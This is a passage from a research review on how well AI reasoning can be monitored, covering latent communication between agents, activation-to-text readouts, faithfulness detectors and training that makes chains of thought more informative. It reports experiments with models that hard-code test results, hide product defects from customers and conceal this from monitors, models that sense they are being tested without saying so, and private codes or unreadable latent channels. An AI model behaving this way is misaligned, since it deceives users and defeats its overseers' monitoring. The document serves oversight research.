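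Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the security score by 20 points, though it left nearly all the reasoning in place. Almost any change to the history seems to have helped on those tasks, so the original agent may have had some unusual problem with them, and the gains are weak evidence that forgetting is good for agents. The paper's own method deletes the blocks of reasoning that are most predictable to a second model. Across all 260 tasks, it raised the average score from 69.9 to 71.8, but only because the security score rose by 22.9 points. The coding score fell by 6.4 points, and the office and web scores fell slightly.

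Their smaller experiments show more about what an agent needs to keep. In one continuation, the agent scored 0.872 whether it kept all its reasoning or only the latest block. Deleting just that block lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all the reasoning lowered it to 0.675. In another case, the agent had already written the relevant code to a file, and clearing its reasoning made no difference. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, the agent ran another command and got the same error.

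Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters most while it is the only record of a result. This would explain much of the disagreement among the other studies. In the file-lock task, every fact remained in the history, so deleted reasoning was mostly replaceable. On SWE-bench, edited files preserve much of the work, and MiniMax's model lost little there. An agent searching the web may have drawn conclusions from dozens of pages that are recorded only in its reasoning.

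Some developers train models to work with a shortened record. Wisznia and colleagues describe SWE-AGILE, which uses a sliding window but carries forward short digests of older reasoning. This training could teach a model to put what it will need later into the digest, whereas an ordinary model hasn't been trained to write notes that will be used without the original reasoning.

### Passing activations instead of text

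Information from text that the software deletes can remain in the activations of the text after it. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, measured this by putting worked examples before a question. Accuracy was 58.4% without the examples and 63.4% with them. When they let the model read both and then deleted the stored activations of the examples, accuracy was still 62.3%. Most of the benefit had passed into the activations at the question's tokens, so a second model given only the words of the question would not receive it.

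Cache-to-Cache tries to pass on such information between two different models. Both read the same question. A small trained network then combines their caches, layer by layer, and the receiving model answers from the result:

$$C_n^{\text{fused}} = C_n + F_n\left(C_n,\ C_m^{\text{sender}}\right)$$

Here $C_n$ is the receiver's own cache at layer $n$, $C_m^{\text{sender}}$ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and $F_n$ is the trained network. A learned switch at each layer determines whether to add anything.

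With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three senders, combining the caches scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than having the sender write an analysis for the receiver. It was also faster. In one pairing, combining the caches took 90 milliseconds, whereas the sender needed 1,312 milliseconds to write its message.

Most of the gain may have come from the trained network rather than from communication between models. In the pairing with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the receiver averaged 37.0% alone, 42.6% with a text message and 48.0% with the sender's cache. It still reached 46.4% when Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, so that no other model's knowledge was involved. The text condition had no comparable training, and answers were limited to 64 tokens, too few for much written reasoning.

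Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, need no trained network because their agents are copies of one model. In their system, LatentMAS, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each of the first three reasons in continuous thoughts, much as Coconut does, and passes its whole cache to the next. Only the solver writes text. Compared with teams that communicate in text, LatentMAS improved accuracy by an average of 2.8% in this arrangement and 4.6% in one where specialists report to a summariser. It was about four times as fast and used 71% to 84% fewer tokens. (The figure of 14.6% in the paper's summary is a comparison with a single model.)

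Zou and colleagues credit the accuracy to the lossless exchange of thoughts. Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) by giving the solver the cache from a different question. If the solver uses the other agents' thoughts about its question, this swap should lower its accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either cache. On medical exam questions, accuracy fell 14.7 points when the cache was replaced with zeros, but only 0.4 points when it was replaced with another question's cache. Accuracy therefore depended on the solver having a well-formed cache, but hardly on which question the cache came from.

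The solver could answer those questions by itself, so Cheng and colleagues built a test it could not solve alone. Only the sender saw four invented names and a code word for each, and the receiver had to match a code word to a name. The researchers also tested Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which passes on the caches of selected layers. The table shows correct answers out of 500 over three runs. Guessing would give about 125.

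| System | Right cache | Cache from another example | Facts given to the receiver as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 500 | 53–60 | 500 |
| KVComm | 153–165 | 111–117 | 499 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 114–117 | 104–126 | 498–500 |

LatentMAS can clearly transmit facts through activations, since with the wrong cache it followed the wrong facts and did worse than guessing. But the receiver also got essentially every answer right when it could read the facts as text, so this test contains no information that text would have lost. The text condition doesn't settle which channel is better, because Cheng and colleagues included it only to confirm that the receiver could do the task.

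Cache-to-Cache was at a disadvantage because it was designed for two models that read the same input. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trains a transfer method for receivers that have not seen the source, and reports that this method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons between Qwen3 models. Without the source, the receiver needed a much larger share of the sender's cache. A second audit, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), also concludes, as Cheng and colleagues did, that overall accuracy can't show what such a message contributes.

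Passing activations also requires the models to be compatible copies or to have a trained network connecting them, and a weak sender can still mislead a stronger receiver. People trying to follow the reasoning lose more than the models do. If each agent in LatentMAS takes 40 steps without writing text, the planner, critic and refiner complete 120 steps before the solver writes anything, and they leave no readable messages. Zou and colleagues provide a debugging mode that converts these steps into text. Fu and colleagues list the absence of explicit text as a possible advantage because it limits how much of the content outsiders can see.

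## Recovering for the reader what the text leaves out

LatentMAS has a debugging mode that serves only human observers, because the agents reach the same answers without it. Other aids are also meant to inform an observer and have little effect on the model's accuracy. Some translate activations into words, while others train or design the model to write down more of what it computes.

### Translating activations into sentences

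A probe tests for one property, which a researcher has to choose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that describes activations in free text. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the vector.

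This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Sheffield and colleagues warned that in a similar loop the words might become an arbitrary code. In Anthropic's tests on three Claude models, the descriptions stayed readable and became more informative during training. For example, they mentioned a user's gender or occupation when it could be inferred from the conversation. But the verbalizer is a full language model and can draw its own inferences, so a correct description doesn't prove that the original model had drawn the same inference.

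Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without writing this down, and the auditors checked such cases with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at finding out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Describing a single vector takes a run of a model as large as the original, so reading every vector behind a long chain of thought would take many times the computation of writing the chain itself.

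### Comparing the readout with the written reasoning

The Jacobian lens is a much cheaper readout, which gives single words instead of sentences. For each layer $\ell$ it uses one matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the last layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. To read a vector, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into a score for each word, as the network does with its last layer's vectors. The highest-scoring words are those the vector makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

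In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues use this lens in a detector called VERITAS. They feed a question and a finished chain of thought to a model and record its vectors at the ends of sentences and clauses, in five successive stretches of the text. They take pairs of chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and average the difference between their vectors at every layer and stretch. The lens turns each average difference into the five words that fit it best. On one dataset, the words that pointed towards a faithful chain included "text", "provided" and "assess".

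For a new chain, VERITAS measures how closely the vectors match these words, where in the network and the text they match, and whether the match keeps changing in the same direction. A simple classifier then predicts the label from these measurements.

The labels come from two benchmarks. BonaFide contains questions with a misleading hint and includes only chains whose answer follows the hint. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. FaithCoT-Bench supplies the other four datasets below, and experts judged whether each of its chains was faithful. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains. Qwen3-4B processed the text. Guessing would give 0.5.

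| Dataset | Language model as judge | Best competing method | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.606 | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.571 | 0.726 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 0.444 | 0.552 | 0.641 |

The best competing method differs from row to row, and VERITAS beats every single competitor by more than nine points when averaged over all five datasets. Its lead over the judges is less impressive because they were models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and reasoning turned off. When Wang and colleagues trained the detector on one FaithCoT-Bench dataset and applied it unchanged to another, it kept 88% to 90% of its score, or about 0.64 based on its average of 0.72 across the benchmark's four datasets.

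The bigger problem is that VERITAS mostly uses activations from models that didn't write the chains. Most chains came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B only processed the finished text. The vectors show how the second model responds to the text, so they can't contain what the first model computed and left out unless the second model works it out again. On BonaFide, a careful reader could also determine the label without activations, by checking whether the text mentions using the hint. The results therefore show that VERITAS classifies texts well, but not that it recovers the computation behind them. A better test would use chains written by the same model that supplies the activations, with labels that don't depend on the wording.

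The lens is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the texts used to calculate $J_\ell$ distort the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, discards the groups that give poor readouts and filters out spurious words. In their tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model was using, but they present this as preliminary.

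Anthropic's interpretability team now gives such tools priority over its older goal of explaining networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites declining monitorability as one reason. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right given the evidence. A readout can give an investigator a lead to check by other means, as in the audit of Opus 4.6, but failing to find anything suspicious in a readout is weak evidence that the model has nothing to find.

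### Rewarding text that predicts the output

Readouts leave the model unchanged. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows. They want to increase the conditional mutual information $I(O; Z \mid X)$, which is how much the chain $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ for someone who already knows the prompt $X$.

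To estimate it, they have the model answer the same prompt $n$ times. They then calculate how probable each output would have been after each of the $n$ chains. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\ln\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the output after its own chain, $\bar p_i$ is its average probability over all $n$ chains, and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens.

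Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and answers C in one of them. C has a probability of 0.9 after the chain from that attempt and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.10$. If C had been equally likely after all four chains, the reward would have been zero, because reading the chain would not have helped predict the answer.

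A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, for instance by starting with "Well" whenever it is about to answer C. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, so that the chain roughly keeps its earlier meaning. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains, so that training concentrates on the rest. The procedure uses no monitor, because rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can teach it to evade that monitor.

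They tried it first on models whose chains of thought had deliberately been made less informative. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote programs to pass the tests it could see. Its programs often failed hidden tests, and its reasoning concealed this from a monitor.

| Training | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
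| Before the repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer text | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative text, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| The same without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The full method and the reward for longer text produced chains of about the same length, so length explains little of the improvement. Undetected cheats fell from about 85 to 17 per 100 programs, mostly because the model cheated less. If the monitor had performed no better than before, the number would still have fallen to about 26. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which the model behaves as before but its text exposes the behaviour, from "replacement", in which both its reasoning and its behaviour change. Both are welcome in a model that cheats, but only revelation helps a reader learn more about what the model was already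 doing.

The second damaged model, a version of GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers and to keep the concealment out of its reasoning. After the new training, it denied the defect in 24.5% of the cases that had one, down from 55.6%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before the training.

In the third case, the experimenters had trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains. They measured monitorability as the geometric mean of Emmons and colleagues' coverage and legibility scores. On graduate-level science questions, shortening had lowered it from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% of the loss on a set of broader exam questions and only 24% on competition mathematics. The paper's summary claim that the method recovers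 "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong for this model. A simple reward for longer text was also competitive here, perhaps because writing more restores many of the steps that compression removes.

The method helped ordinary models too. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of harmful requests and had a monitor predict from part of its reasoning whether the answer would be safe. On held-out requests, the monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about five points on each of the other two, even though the chains became shorter. A probe on the activations also predicted the outcome better.

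### More informative is not always more faithful

This reward doesn't measure whether a chain explains why the model chose its answer, as the example of the professor who favours C shows. The professor's remark is in the prompt for every attempt. If it sways the model so strongly that every attempt ends in C, then C is equally likely after every chain. All the chains get a reward of zero, whether the model admits deferring to the professor or writes about oxidation states. If some attempts end in other answers, "I'm going with C" will predict the output perfectly without giving the reason for it.

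*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, proves that some mutual information between text and output is necessary for monitoring but isn't sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract the information or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Anwar and colleagues tested separately whether faithfulness improved. They cut the reasoning short to see how much the output depended on it, and had a language model judge whether the output agreed with the reasoning. Both measures improved for the two models that had learned to conceal things. Before the repair, the programming model often described a general solution but wrote a program that hard-coded the expected test results. Afterwards, its description matched its program more often.

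On the harmful requests, monitors got better at predicting the model's output from its written reasoning, but the output did not depend more on that reasoning. The predictions improved because the model less often wrote that it planned to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer.

They also repeated the resampling experiment of Du and colleagues, which identifies steps that change the probability of the final answer. On moral conflicts, the share of chains with at least one such step rose after training from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a suggestion. This is weak evidence that the training makes the reasoning affect the answer more, because the confidence intervals overlap widely in both cases and the chains had become about twice as long, which left more places to find such a step.

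### Training for consistency across inputs

Another approach compares a model's behaviour on several related inputs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many faults are invisible in any single answer. A model that agrees with each user may give a sensible reason every time, and only a comparison between users reveals the pattern. They propose to train on groups of inputs with a function that scores how well the outputs fit together:

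$$\phi = \mathbb{1}[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)] - 1$$

$R$ specifies how two inputs are related and $S$ how the two outputs should then be related. The score is 0 if the model is consistent and −1 if it isn't. In the chemistry example, $R$ would hold if the two prompts differ only in the professor's remark, and $S$ would require the same answer.

The same framework can compare a model's statements about itself with what it does. Suppose a model explains that it chose C because of an oxidation state. The experimenter changes the compound so that the oxidation state supports B, and separately removes the professor. If the model switches to B after the first change and stays with C after the second, the results support its explanation. If only removing the professor changes the answer, training can correct the mismatch by changing either the explanation, so that it mentions the professor,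 or the behaviour, so that the professor no longer affects the answer.

The first approach gives the reader missing information, while the second reduces the influence that would need reporting, which may be preferable when that influence is unwanted. Pres and colleagues expect the two to support each other, since a well-behaved model is easier to explain. Their position paper proposes a framework but doesn't establish how well such training would work on long chains of thought. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, because a model can be consistent in agreeing with the user. The training also covers only the input changes that somebody thought to make.

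### What ordinary reinforcement learning does

Training on correct answers sometimes makes chains of thought more monitorable at first, without any of these methods. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models mentioned hints more often early in training, but the rate then levelled off. To investigate when monitorability improves, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026, *Monitorability as a Free Gift*) trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

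The monitor was tested mainly on planted hints. Its score is the share of influenced answers it caught multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
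| All kinds of data | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat inflated, because they use the best checkpoint from that period and scores fluctuate. The differences between types of data are more informative. Adding a final stage of instruction-following training to models trained on the other types of data raised their peak scores from 0.54 to 0.64 and from 0.42 to 0.57. Monitorability did not reliably increase with ability.

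Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the gain in monitorability to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt. Greater attention to the prompt may lead a model to mention a hint more often. They did not find that answers depended more strongly on the written reasoning, and attention from the answer to the reasoning often fell as monitorability rose. So this improvement, too, is in how informative the text is.

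OpenAI found that monitorability increased early in two of its large training runs and changed little afterwards. Those runs predate GPT-6 Astra, whose control over its reasoning text increased during reinforcement learning.

Hiding the chain of thought from the monitor that helps set the reward removes one source of pressure on it, but rewards on the output alone can still make it harder to monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this happens. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. And because an answer depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with regular training.

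### Getting the model to write more

Developers can make a model rely more on text instead of improving the text it already writes. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger model of equal ability.

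This approach uses more computation for each answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". If a developer could have used that computation to let the larger model reason for longer, the tax also includes a small loss of ability. Each answer may also take longer, which the comparison doesn't account for. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model departed from the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

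In the post *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a team working with Geodesic Research objects that small models are also expensive to train to the same level. Reinforcement learning improves a model less efficiently than pretraining does, and some work, such as recalling facts, is better done inside a forward pass. The team wants to keep the large model but let it use its upper layers only when a token requires them.

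Their model can stop early. At every fifth layer, a small added component gives a probability of exiting. If the model exits at layer 15 of 28, its vector stays frozen for the remaining layers, and the model picks the next token directly from it. An ordinary model can use the layers left over from an easy token to prepare results for later tokens. Exiting early leaves less opportunity for this, and the team hopes the model will write those results down instead.

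Training has two stages. First the model learns to exit at layers where its prediction already nearly matches the final one. Then reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalises the average depth used. The team has completed only the first stage, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At its preferred setting, the model exited early on 47% of tokens but saved only 6.4% of its layers, about two per token. A judge rated the coherence of its text at 7.5 out of 10, down from 8.9. The most aggressive setting saved 22.4% of the layers, but coherence fell to 1.1.

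These figures show that the mechanism works, but not that any reasoning has moved into the text. The team acknowledges that the model might learn to write filler that only gives it more forward passes. Early exits also don't reduce the opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of unwritten steps, as long as a difficult token can still use all 28 layers. The method could, however, reduce hidden preparation during easy tokens.

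An observer can also ask the model for more text afterwards. OpenAI kept the prompt, reasoning and answer in the model's input and added a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question helped further. Most of the new information was in the reasoning the model wrote before its reply. The method needs no extra computation until someone wants a closer look. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which was not the one it had used. A chain of thought written afterwards could be a similar reconstruction.

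Another proposal is to have a second model paraphrase each piece of reasoning before the first model rereads it. Experimenters have used paraphrases to test for hidden codes, but here paraphrasing would be a permanent safeguard, so training would do little to reward such a code. The software would also have to rebuild the KV cache from the new words, which would discard any results the model had computed in its activations but not written down. This method would require an extra model call for every piece of text, and the paraphrases would introduce errors. These could be serious, since Resck and colleagues found that paraphrases changed answers more often than deliberately inserted mistakes did. Paraphrasing also wouldn't reveal an influence that the text never mentioned.

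### Validation without a ground truth

No one has a correct record of the reasoning a model actually did, so researchers test these aids indirectly. Anthropic tests whether its verbalizer helps rebuild a vector. VERITAS is checked against labels based on whether a hint is mentioned or on an expert's judgement. Anwar and colleagues test whether their training makes outputs easier to predict, and OpenAI tests whether longer reasoning helps a monitor reach the right verdict, with each test covering one aspect of the reasoning.

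A method that does well by one standard may do poorly by another. Wang and colleagues compared VERITAS with several methods, including one that cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues did. With Qwen3-4B, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.722 against the experts' labels on TruthfulQA, but only 0.537 on BonaFide. The two kinds of label identify different faults, as do hint tests and tests of reliance. The experts on FaithCoT-Bench agreed closely, but they were judging visible text and could all have missed the same hidden influence.

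Researchers come closest to a ground truth when they create the fault themselves, by planting a hint or training a model to cheat, and then check whether a tool detects it. But a fault trained in over a few hundred steps may look different inside the network from one that arose during ordinary training. For faults that arose during ordinary training, researchers can only check whether methods with different weaknesses agree. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 when it compared the verbalizer's descriptions with other interpretability techniques and with the effects of changing the prompt. Changing the prompt is the most independent of these checks, because it tests a prediction about behaviour and doesn't rely on reading the activations correctly.
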